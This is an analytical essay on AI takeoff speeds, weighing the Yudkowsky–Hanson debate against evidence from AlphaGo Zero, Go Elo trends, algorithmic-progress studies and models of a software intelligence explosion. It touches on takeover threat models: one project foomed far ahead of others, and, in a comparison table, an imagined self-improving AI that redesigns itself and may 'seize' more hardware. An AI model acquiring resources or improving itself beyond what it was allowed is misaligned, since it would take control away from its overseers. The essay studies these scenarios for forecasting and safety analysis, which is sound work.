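At the pace of the three-day run, one machine would have needed more than 70 years to play the training games of AlphaGo Zero's forty-day run, and longer if the larger network was slower. No hobbyist could have afforded that much computing power in 2017. DeepMind was part of a wider trend towards using more of it. According to *On AI and Compute*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI found in 2018 that the computing power behind the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. That is more than a hundredfold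 increase over two years (2^(24/3.5)). Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, accounts for a factor of 2 to 2.5 over the same period. The remaining factor of about fifty has to come mainly from buying more chips, using them for longer or choosing chips better suited to the work.

Atari games show how much extra computing power and practice can distort a measure of progress. In a 2018 review of his forecasts, Brundage compared the best programs by their median score across about fifty games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100. The best score rose from about 150 in 2016 to 434 by the end of 2017, as he had predicted, but the program that scored 434 had used far more computing power and practice. The best program with ordinary resources scored 223. Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari programs whom Brundage consulted,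 said that comparing the 434 with older results mostly measured the resources available to researchers.

For Go, DeepMind's experiment with network designs and the small amount of computation needed to train KataGo are direct evidence that better methods mattered as well as computing power. KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in training computation means that better methods and engineering were worth nearly six doublings of hardware. This fits earlier findings. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which included Go, found that better algorithms had usually contributed between half as much as better hardware and about as much, mostly in small steps.

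So "improve and simplify the architecture" is at best half of the explanation. DeepMind's design needed the training hardware to become strong, and the hardware would have helped no more than faster processors did in 2005 if the design couldn't use it. The hardware's role could support either side of the debate. An economy supplies money and chips, which fits Hanson's view, but Yudkowsky's 2008 list of routes to a foom included an AI that suddenly gets much more computing power. A general design that keeps turning computing power into skill makes that route more plausible.

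Brundage also suggested that the whole span of human skill may be fairly narrow, because hardware alone improved AlphaGo's play so much. If DeepMind had begun the project ten or twenty years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one jump. Such a jump becomes likely when a good method is developed late, after plenty of hardware is already available.

### The gradualist reply

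Grace answered that kind of argument in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. If adding hardware brings very large gains, developers should already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI approaches human level. Progress would jump only if the opportunity to gain so much from hardware appeared suddenly, for instance because someone had just found the one algorithm that matters. Grace thought this was possible but saw no strong reason to expect it, since people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps.

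The review makes a similar point about thresholds. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, gunmakers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money, because the better gun would also cost far more. Grace offered this as a theoretical argument and was unsure how well history supports it.

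Grace, who lists AlphaZero separately, had heard it called a discontinuity in the ability of one system to play several games, but had not investigated the claim. She would take it as a reason to expect more jumps around AGI if it held up and people had previously worked on that ability. The second condition matters because an ability that nobody has worked on can improve suddenly once somebody does.

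Paul Christiano developed this line of thought furthest. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that Christiano took over the gradualist side from Hanson, who had expected copies of human brains to come first, a prospect that looked less likely as machine learning advanced. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history.

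His main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. He thought the comparison with chimpanzees was misleading because evolution was not selecting for the kind of usefulness humans have, so that usefulness could increase suddenly as a side effect of something else. AI developers aim at usefulness directly, and whatever people aim at tends to improve more smoothly.

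Go looks like a counterexample, because people had been trying to build strong Go programs for decades. In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano said he thought Yudkowsky was "significantly overestimating" how far AlphaZero had broken with the trend. They took the proper test to be how fast Elo ratings rose with time or with spending on research. Christiano expected a reasonably smooth curve once spending was included. He thought a jump like AlphaGo's happens when a large laboratory enters a field in which a single programmer has been setting the records, and that even then it takes a few years.

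The record supports Christiano on how much effort went into Go. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 members, by Brundage's count, when Facebook had one or two people on Go. Some programmers had worked on computer Go full time since about 1990, so it was not quite a hobby. But no earlier project came close to DeepMind's in staff or machines. Brundage had reached the same conclusion five years before Christiano, and had asked forecasters to adjust for effort as well as for hardware and data.

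The explanation works well for the rise from Zen's level to Lee Sedol's, but less well for the period after March 2016, when the large laboratory was already there and its programs gained about 1,400 more Elo points in nineteen months. Christiano could answer that a laboratory needs several years to use up the easy gains in a neglected field, which may be true but makes the theory harder to test. He also admitted that he did not know in much detail what had happened in Go, and neither man had figures for the spending. Yudkowsky wondered whether the Elo scale still measures the same thing among a few programs far above human level, and Christiano agreed that it is extremely problematic there.

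### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky did not dispute that money might explain the sharp rise in Go, but he objected to the inference from Go to AGI. In his paraphrase to Christiano, the gradualist has to say that nothing similar can happen with AGI because everyone will by then be spending as much as they can afford, as in a mature manufacturing industry. Christiano accepted most of this. He expected huge investment, perhaps trillions of dollars, but thought far less would be enough to prevent another jump like AlphaGo's. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending rose from 100 billion dollars to a trillion in a single year.

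Yudkowsky doubted that the investment would be spread so evenly. He thought a technology might be earning trillions while its most important variant received little funding, so someone could put a billion dollars into that variant before anyone else had tried a hundred million. He also thought regulation would keep early AI out of much of the economy, so investment might never reach the scale Christiano imagined. Christiano thought a neglected variant was unlikely, because a method that helps with general problem-solving should help with most of what people already do with machine learning, giving everyone a reason to use it.

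How to interpret the jump in Go depends heavily on how broadly one defines the field. Go programming was a tiny field in 2014, but deep learning was already attracting large sums, and AlphaGo's developers applied its methods to a neglected problem. The jump is easy to explain if the field is Go programming alone, which had received little investment, but if the field includes deep learning, the jump happened somewhere busy and competitive, which is closer to what Yudkowsky fears.

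Yudkowsky also objected that Christiano's case seems to assume that a system with 95 percent of the necessary technology will have about 95 percent of the effect. He wrote that AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. Its forerunners are easy to list, but they do not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. He gave Bitcoin as another example, since no currency a year earlier had both most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

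AlphaGo is a good example of how small differences in technology can decide whether a large investment pays off. The 2015 version was barely better than Crazy Stone on one GPU but beat a professional on 176. Bitcoin is a weak example of abrupt progress because, although its design was sudden, it began with almost no users and took years to matter. Go programs also improved fairly steadily up to 2013, measured in handicap stones, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol perhaps two to four years ahead of that trend. Christiano's argument about the economy can tolerate a lead of that size if the earlier systems are already useful and widely used. The lead is more than enough for Yudkowsky's argument, since a project two years ahead of everyone else in general intelligence would have all the time his version of foom requires.

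## Hanson's reply that AlphaGo Zero is one general tool among many

However far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was, it was ahead only at Go. Hanson's reply of 22 October 2017 concerned abilities across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. He argued that AlphaGo Zero was little evidence about these, in roughly five steps:

1. Computer scientists have long had simple general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Sorting methods put lists in order, and linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data, makes better predictions than people do.
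2. Each of these tools is useful in many fields, but together they have not come close to producing human-level AI.
3. People solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools. The main difficulty is usually managing the complexity, and the overall design matters much less than the mass of detail.
4. AlphaGo Zero is a new tool of this kind, or a product of one, and researchers will find more.
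5. Finding one more tool is therefore hardly any evidence about whether simple tools will ever be enough.

Hanson granted that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool with a specific use, so the large gains from DeepMind's changes to its network design don't contradict him. He described the view he was rejecting as the idea that once people have enough good tools, a few fairly obvious combinations might do almost every job at a human level, and the team that found the last missing tool could then foom.

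The fifth step depends on how many tools are missing. One more tool is a thousandth of the work if human-level AI takes a thousand tools, but a tenth if it takes ten. Hanson expects a large number because of experience with ordinary software, but his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether AI will resemble ordinary software.

Hanson thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are already both strong and broad, such as the human brain. A commenter argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the human genome holds only about 770 megabytes and people share 98.8 percent of it with chimpanzees. But the remaining 1.2 percent is about 9 megabytes, enough for about 200,000 lines of code. Much of that DNA may have no effect on the brain, so the size of the genome doesn't settle how complex the brain's design is.

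### Why lumpiness is the crux

Suppose a project has ten stages that take a day each, and a new tool makes one of them a hundred times faster. The project now takes 9.01 days, which is only about 11 percent faster. If the tool did the same for nine of the stages, the project would take 1.09 days and run about nine times faster. For one discovery to start a foom, it would similarly need to have a large effect on most of the tasks that matter. AlphaGo Zero's results measure how much its method helps with one task, and a higher Elo rating would not show how many other tasks it helps with.

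*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a more general version of this reasoning. When a system needs several subproblems solved at once, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. When the subproblems are alternatives, progress on them is partly independent, so lucky and unlucky results tend to average out. Either way, a large jump in the whole system becomes less likely. This assumes there are many separate subproblems. If a few underlying abilities, such as learning from other people, support nearly all human skills, an AI that reached human level in those few would start to surpass people at many tasks at about the same time.

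Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson considered the extreme case in which human-level AI arrives in one step after an average wait of 200 years. The chance of arrival is then half a percent every year, starting now, which he thought high enough to justify preparing. If it instead takes 100 independent steps averaging two years each, the expected wait is still 200 years, but the standard deviation is only about 20 years (2 × √100), and arrival within five years is practically impossible. Hanson's view of innovation therefore supports both his doubts about a foom and his lack of urgency.

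A local foom needs more than a large innovation. In a 2023 essay, Hanson called three things quite rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. For illustration, if each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, all three would coincide once in a thousand cases. One reader objected that the first two probably go together, since a technology that improves many abilities is likely to be a large advance. If half of all very lumpy advances in this example were also broad, the chance would rise to one in 200.

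### The evidence from innovations and citations

Hanson accepted that some innovations are very large, citing nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, but argued that most of the total value comes from small ones. He told AI Impacts that the speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives had risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and that even the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. A big idea also needs small insights before it works, and these spread its effect over time. He was happy to call AlphaGo "a lump", but thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing.

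In a March 2018 blog post, Hanson proposed a test of whether recent progress in machine learning came in unusually large lumps. Researchers had found that dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives almost the same distribution in most fields. A paper with 20 citations in a field that averages 5 is about as unusual as one with 120 in a field that averages 30. Hanson reasoned that unusually large lumps should make citations in machine learning unusually unequal, but he expected that they were not.

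*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) comes close to this test. It found that citations were distributed more unequally among AI papers than among other papers in the same disciplines. The top 20 percent of AI papers received about 80 percent of the citations, and the top half received 95 percent. This counts slightly against Hanson's expectation, but the evidence is indirect because the study covered the use of AI across the sciences, not research on machine learning itself.

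The implications of such figures for the very largest advances depend on the shape of the distribution. The table compares two common shapes, both set so that the top 20 percent of papers receive 80 percent of citations. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the citation counts follow a bell curve. A power law has a heavier tail, which means that extremely high counts are more likely.

| Share of all citations received by | Lognormal | Power law |
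|---|---|---|
| top 50 percent of papers | 95% | 91% |
| top 20 percent | 80% | 80% |
| top 1 percent | 26% | 53% |
| top 0.01 percent | 2% | 28% |

The lognormal curve matches the reported 95 percent better, and it supports Hanson, because even the top one in 10,000 papers accounts for little of the total. But he also told AI Impacts that the value of tools follows a power law. If its tail is as heavy as the one in the table, a handful of innovations could matter enormously even if AI follows the usual pattern.

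Citations are also a poor measure of how much an advance achieves. *Bounded Rationality in Scholarly Knowledge Discovery* (2017) attributes the unequal distribution of citations to readers' limited attention. If readers in every field divide their attention in the same way, citation patterns will look alike even where the advances differ greatly in size. Hanson noted that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. He thought this unlikely, but it would make his test useless because the distribution of ranks is always the same. Commenters added that companies may keep their most important results secret.

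He later suggested that patents would be more relevant. In the same 2017 study, 85 percent of patents had fewer than ten citations, compared with almost 70 percent of physics papers, so citations are more unequally distributed among patents. This comparison doesn't show whether the distribution is more unequal for AI patents than for other patents, which was Hanson's question.

Yin and Wang (2026) studied performance directly in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, examining when new records occurred in nine domains, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing. Their AI data covered 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms. In every domain, records came in bursts separated by long periods without any, and the patterns were very similar across domains. This supports Hanson's belief that AI progress resembles progress elsewhere, though Yin and Wang measured the timing of records, not the size of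 the gains.

Their results give less support to his reasoning about warning time. If records came independently, the variance in their number would be no larger than the average, so a task that averaged 100 records would have a standard deviation of at most 10. Yin and Wang found that the variance grew roughly with the square of the average. Bursts of records tend to lead to more records and quiet periods tend to last, so the steps do not average out as they do in the calculation with 100 independent steps, and progress through many small steps can still be hard to predict.

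Yin and Wang also compared open and closed competitions, which is relevant to locality. In programming contests, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the best solution so far as when they could not. In closed data-science competitions, the current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell steadily. As Hanson would expect, sharing sped up the whole field, but secrecy gave the leader the growing advantage that Yudkowsky feared.

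Statistical models of AI benchmarks give no strong reason to expect a huge jump, but they are based on little data. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* uses data from video game speedrunning, in which players try to finish a game as fast as possible, because even the longest-running AI benchmarks had seen only about a dozen improvements. Its model suggests that large sudden improvements are infrequent but possible.

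### Does architecture matter by 10 percent or a hundredfold?

When AI Impacts asked what would change his mind, Hanson named large, lumpy innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance. He said he would also be influenced by evidence of an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates. He recalled that papers from his years in AI research presented a diagram of a system's architecture as the key to its success, but that most good systems were good because someone had put a lot of work into the details.

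He suggested an experiment in which researchers vary both the architecture and the effort that goes into filling it in, then measure how much each contributes. An architecture that improves a system by 10 percent is worth having but will not put any team far ahead, while one that improves it by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put one team far ahead of the others.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) have now run something close to this experiment on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured how much less computation the transformer needs than the LSTM, an older type of network, to predict text equally well. In their small experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the level of performance both designs had to reach. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they estimated that switching from LSTMs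 to early transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements they counted together contributed only 2.6.

Because these gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the switch accounts for 72 percent of the total. That is very lumpy progress, but the figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed published results instead and estimated the transformer's advantage at a factor of about 7, or 20 percent of the gains from algorithms over nine years. By either estimate, architecture matters by far more than 10 percent.

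This is the kind of evidence Hanson asked for, and it should move him somewhat towards Yudkowsky's view on architecture. It is much weaker evidence for a local foom. Researchers published the transformer in 2017 and it became the dominant design across the field, so no single team kept the advantage. Its benefits also grew with the computing budget, so most of them arrived over several years of increasing spending. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that even a fundamental breakthrough may not lead to large gains immediately, and that small experiments may fail to reveal its value.

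### Is a learning method comparable to sorting?

The obvious objection to Hanson's list of tools is that a sorting routine does only one job, while AlphaGo Zero's method produces programs that each do a job. A programmer writing a sorting routine has to specify every step, but with self-play the programmer specifies the rules and how to tell who won, and training finds the rest. One commenter under Hanson's reply drew the same distinction between the trained network, which plays one game, and the whole system, which can learn to play many.

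Hanson's list partly addresses this, because it includes linear regression, which is also a learning method. The same procedure can predict house prices or crop yields, depending on the data. AlphaGo Zero's method added the ability to learn something as complicated as expert Go play. In the comments, Hanson denied that it gave a bigger advantage over a wider range of tasks than earlier tools. He was right about the range, since people use regression in almost every field that collects data. But AlphaGo Zero's advantage was enormous, while regression usually gives a modest one. A foom would need both an enormous advantage and a very wide range, and no tool on either man's list had both in 2017.

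AlphaZero soon extended the method's range slightly by succeeding at chess and shogi. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) described it as an algorithm for any two-player strategy game, given the rules and plenty of hardware. This made it hard to argue that the method worked only because of a peculiarity of Go. But chess and shogi share the features that make Go suitable for the method, such as complete information and exact simulation. Success at these three games is therefore much weaker evidence of generality than success at Go, medical diagnosis and plumbing would be.

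Another commenter argued that people didn't evolve separate mental modules for physics, chemistry or computer science. These abilities were by-products of others, so an AI that acquired general reasoning should get them all at once. Someone who favoured Hanson's view replied that a toolbox has no single tool for building wardrobes or chests of drawers, only hammers, saws and screwdrivers that each do a narrow part of many jobs. A mind could likewise be general because it has enough specialised tools and knows how to combine them. The analogy shows that general ability doesn't require a single general mechanism, though it doesn't indicate how many tools a mind needs.

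Hanson returned to this dispute in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a blog post from February 2019. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, with one service learning a task and another performing it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that in deep learning, a system trained as a whole usually outperforms one that people have divided into parts. Shah therefore expected a single agent to outperform Drexler's services at most tasks.

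Hanson thought these critics were making a typical beginner's mistake: overestimating how easy it is to build large software systems without much internal structure. He pointed out that even the best machine learning systems of the time had a lot of structure, and he expected systems of much wider scope to need more. AlphaGo Zero improved after DeepMind merged two networks into one and removed the handcrafted features, which fits Shah's pattern. But it still depended on a separate tree search that people had designed, which fits Hanson's view. Language models, which do many kinds of task with one network, were later a much more direct test of the disagreement.

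### Would any result count against the reply?

On Sam Harris's podcast, Yudkowsky recalled Hanson's claim that things will change once AI systems become general. He said he had replied by asking "what changes your mind short of the world actually ending". If Hanson can call every new success one more tool, nothing would count against his view until some system had outgrown the rest of the world, and by then it would be too late to learn from it. A LessWrong commenter made a similar complaint about the words "simple" and "complex". AlphaGo Zero is complex compared with a plain convolutional network and simple compared with a brain. If one can always say that human-level AI needs something more complex than DeepMind's latest system, "complex" has no definite meaning.

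The charge is fair about game-playing programs, but too strong against Hanson's whole position. He said in 2018 that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence than one. He also proposed the citation test and, in 2019, the comparison of architectures. All of these could have gone against him without the world ending. Their weakness is that he didn't say how unequal citations would have to be, or how large and close together two lumps would have to be, before he gave up his view.

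Yudkowsky's question also applies to his own position. If each impressive new system counts as evidence for a foom, he should say what record of progress would count against one. In 2008 he had said that an AI rising smoothly past the human level without insight into its own workings would do so. But a poor result in one game would have weakened his view as little as AlphaGo Zero weakened Hanson's.

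### A Bayesian example

The invented numbers below illustrate the disagreement about AlphaGo Zero. Each row starts from even odds between the two views and multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio.

| Assumption | Probability of the result on Yudkowsky's view | Probability on Hanson's view | Even odds become | Probability of Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result would be surprising if Hanson is right | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
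| It would be fairly ordinary if Hanson is right | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| As in the second row, but Yudkowsky's view also predicted it poorly | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 to 1 | 38% |

The first two rows differ only in the probability on Hanson's view, which is the number Yudkowsky and Hanson mainly disagree about. Yudkowsky would choose about 0.2. He argued in the essay MIRI published that if even AIs as general as humans are supposed to improve slowly, one domain at a time and with parts from a large market, then a less general system should not have looked like AlphaGo Zero. Hanson would choose about 0.5, because he expects researchers to find a powerful simple tool occasionally and never thought narrow software needed the support of a whole economy.

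Hanson is right that a narrow system should need fewer parts than a broad one, so the simplicity of a Go program is not surprising on his view. But his view also emphasises accumulated detail, and the best chess programs of the time still depended on decades of handcrafted rules. Someone who held that view in 2015 would probably not have expected a program to drop all human knowledge of Go and improve. An intermediate probability for the result on Hanson's view, such as 0.35, therefore seems reasonable. The result then multiplies the odds on Yudkowsky's view by about 1.7, a noticeable shift but too small to change the mind of anyone who started far from even odds.

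The figure of 0.6 for Yudkowsky's view may be too high, since he wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo. If the right figure is 0.3 and Hanson's 0.5 is correct, the result slightly favours Hanson, as the last row of the table shows. The numbers also depend on how one describes the result. "A new method produced a very strong program for one game" is quite likely on either view, while "a simple method made centuries of human knowledge unnecessary" is much less likely on Hanson's.

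## Is self-play a small case of self-improvement?

The dispute over tools left out the largest part of Yudkowsky's 2008 case, which was about an AI that improves its own means of improving. AlphaGo Zero looks like a small example, because its search improved its network, which in turn improved its search.

### What changed during training

The table compares AlphaGo Zero's loop with the recursive self-improvement that Yudkowsky described.

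| Part of the system | AlphaGo Zero during a training run | Self-improving AI as imagined in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the task | improved | improves |
| Quality of the training examples | improved, because a better network guided the search | improves |
| Learning algorithm | fixed | the AI redesigns it |
| Size and layout of the network | fixed | the AI redesigns it |
| Hardware | fixed | the AI may rent, buy or seize more |

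Self-play resembles self-improvement in that AlphaGo Zero improved its own training examples, which helped it improve further. But DeepMind had set the method it used to learn from those examples, and that method didn't change.

DeepMind enlarged the network and retuned the search between runs. The tuning used a network from a preliminary run, so an early network played a small part in setting up the later ones, though people decided what to tune. A self-improving AI of the kind debated in 2008 would do this work itself, and would get better at it with each gain in ability. AlphaGo Zero only got better at Go, and skill at Go doesn't help with designing a neural network.

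Whether self-play counts as self-improvement depends on the definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that some people apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which covers almost every technology in history. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. AlphaGo Zero easily meets the first definition but not the second. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of researchers, chips and other outside inputs stayed constant, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about.

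### Amplification and distillation

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* helps to explain where a loop like this ends. Search amplifies the network's judgement, and distillation is the training step that teaches the network to match the search. If A is the network and S(A) is the same network with search, each round trains a new network to come as close as possible to S(A):

A(next) ≈ S(A).

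Christiano wrote that the process converges towards a fixed point, here a network A for which S(A) = A. Looking ahead no longer changes the network's choice of moves, so it can learn nothing more from search. A perfect Go player would be a fixed point, but so could an imperfect one whose search failed to reveal its mistakes. This may partly explain KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups, since even millions of simulations per move often failed to correct it.

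Christiano was interested in the loop for its use in alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises a reward, and it isn't clear how to write one that captures what people care about. Instead of using tree search, a question-answering system might break a question into pieces, answer each one, and learn to give the combined answer directly. If every round preserved the system's aims, developers could make it far more capable while keeping it aligned.

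That argument requires each round to make the system somewhat better without corrupting it. It doesn't depend on how large the gains are, how long a round takes or whether one project gets ahead of the others, so it is as compatible with the slow takeoff Christiano expected as with a fast one.

A commenter pointed out that every game of Go has a winner, even if both players move at random, so the results keep correcting the network. A system that learns from its own extended reasoning, as Christiano proposed, has no such correction unless its developers provide one, and its errors might grow along with its abilities.

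*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced Expert Iteration, which is essentially the same loop as AlphaGo Zero's. Anthony and his colleagues called the search the expert and the network the apprentice. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search at Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Playing without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so distillation had lost almost none of the search's playing strength.

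With the network guiding it, the search won 97 percent of its games against the plain search, while a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent. By the Elo formula, the network added about 600 points and the doubling about 40. The network also halved the search's speed, which slightly reduces the network's advantage. After further rounds, later apprentices comfortably outperformed experts from earlier in training, even without searching.

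### Why the gains shrank

AlphaGo Zero improved steeply at first and then much more slowly. In the three-day run, it went from random play to surpassing AlphaGo Lee, which was rated 3,739, in 36 hours. The forty-day run used a larger network and ended at 5,185. Even if random play is rated zero, which overrates it, the early climb averaged about 100 points an hour. The rest of the climb to 5,185 averaged less than 2 points an hour. These figures combine two runs, so they only roughly show the shape of the curve.

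Anthony and colleagues identified two limits on the gain from each round. The first is how much stronger the search is than the network guiding it, because the network can gain no more than this advantage. The second is how much of the advantage the network learns.

After forty days, AlphaGo Zero's network could still have learned a lot from its search. Searching added 2,130 points to the network's rating in DeepMind's tournament, although the searches there were longer than those used in training. The second limit therefore seems the likelier cause of the slowdown, with a network of fixed size becoming less able to learn what the search found. A larger network would have been an obvious remedy, but only people could make that change.

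A simple model shows what determines whether such a loop levels off. Suppose each round's gain is k times the previous one, much like the k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. If the first gain is g, the total after n rounds is

total = g × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k), for any k other than 1.

The table starts both loops with a gain of 100 points.

| Round | Gain if k = 0.8 | Total if k = 0.8 | Gain if k = 1.1 | Total if k = 1.1 |
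|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 41 | 336 | 146 | 611 |
| 10 | 13 | 446 | 236 | 1,594 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 494 | 612 | 5,727 |

If k is 0.8, the total never exceeds 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500. If k is exactly 1, every round adds 100 points, and if k is 1.1, the total has no ceiling as long as k stays at that level.

The model leaves out the length of a round, which is easy to confuse with k. A loop with k at 0.8 and one-hour rounds would make almost 90 percent of its total gain in ten hours. A loop with k at 1.1 and one-year rounds would need ten years to gain 1,594 points. Over a single day, the first loop would look far more alarming, although only the second has gains that grow from round to round. AlphaGo Zero resembles the first loop, because its early speed came from how quickly DeepMind's machines could play games, and its later gains shrank.

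The choice of scale complicates this a little. Each 400-point gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady gain in points means exponential growth in those odds. A curve that flattens on one scale may keep rising steeply on another, and no scale for general intelligence is obviously the right one.

### Speed without self-improvement

In the essay that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argued that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He did not claim that AlphaGo Zero was an example of recursive self-improvement. His argument is correct as a statement about the speed of progress in one game. It also suggests a further argument, that if AI can gain ability this quickly while people do all the research, it should gain ability even faster once AI does the research too.

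The obvious reply is that this changes the thesis. In the 2008 debate, self-improvement explained why an AI's gains would continue until it was overwhelmingly capable. It also helped explain why the gains would stay with one project, since that project's output became its own input. Without self-improvement, both claims need another explanation. In Go, people did the research, each training run levelled off, and other groups soon caught up.

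Yudkowsky can fairly answer that he didn't invent the broader thesis after the fact. His 2008 posts listed several routes to a foom, and in 2017 he wrote that we can learn about the speed of capability gains from systems that do not improve themselves, which I think is right. But evidence for one route does not automatically support the others. The Go result is a reason to expect AI to pass quickly through the human range at tasks it can easily practise. It is very little evidence about whether k would be above 1 if AI did AI research, because that depends on how hard it is to find each further improvement in AI methods, and AlphaGo Zero never had to find any.

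### Would automated AI research accelerate?

Eth and Davidson (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research group Forethought. They considered what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers while the amount of hardware stayed constant. AlphaGo Zero's hardware was also fixed during a run, but these AIs could change the architecture, training methods and data. If such changes alone made progress faster and faster, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. They weighed this feedback loop against diminishing returns, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

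Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) emphasise in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that a feedback loop alone does not guarantee acceleration. They use r for the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. A doubling of software is any improvement as useful as halving the computing power needed to run the same AI.

A simplified case shows why r matters. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the software is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

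| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, a 1,024-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 12 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | about 15 months |

Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. According to the table, that range could mean anything from almost no progress to a thousandfold improvement in little more than a year. Estimates for individual fields, based only on efficiency gains, also vary: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for general problem solvers. The estimate for chess, the field most like Go, is below the threshold.

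Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50 percent chance that the software loop alone would produce accelerating progress, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They expect any acceleration to end as the technology approaches its limits, making the whole curve S-shaped. The chance rises to about 75 percent when they include AI that also designs better chips, and to about 90 percent when they add robots that build the chips. The loop that includes chip factories depends on physical production, so it is closer to the economy-wide growth that Hanson expected than to one program rewriting itself.

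The software loop could be slowed because experiments need computing power and training a new system can take months. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms would make both experiments and training faster and reduce the computing power they need. That is plausible, but researchers can use the freed computing power for larger experiments instead of quicker ones. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the central estimate of r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and one reader worried that people would mistake the formality of their model for evidence. The worry seems justified because the range for r extends so far on both sides of the threshold. The models still help identify what needs to be measured. AlphaGo Zero's training curve contains no information about r because the learning software never changed.

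Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. In their basic model, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating, with outside inputs held constant, if

a + b × c > 1.

Here, *a* is the effect of better existing algorithms on the rate of finding new ones, *b* is the effect of more capable AI on that rate, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities. For AlphaGo Zero, *b* was zero, because a stronger Go player did not find better learning algorithms.

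For today's AI, b is clearly above zero. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. This suggests that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026, though they found evidence that the figure was rising.

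An acceleration could start and then stop. If AI helps with only some parts of research, the other parts eventually limit overall progress. If software already runs at half the maximum speed the hardware allows, for example, optimisation can at most double its speed. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms, where it can check results easily, without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy. Such an acceleration would be recursive self-improvement, but it would not necessarily lead to the overwhelming general capability that a foom requires.

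### How well AI chooses experiments

Part of what AI contributes to research can now be measured directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments and interprets the results, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. To separate this judgement from programming skill, the model under test only described experiments and drew conclusions, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Twenty-four human experts also took part, with at least two trying each task under the same limits, and the best human attempt became the standard.

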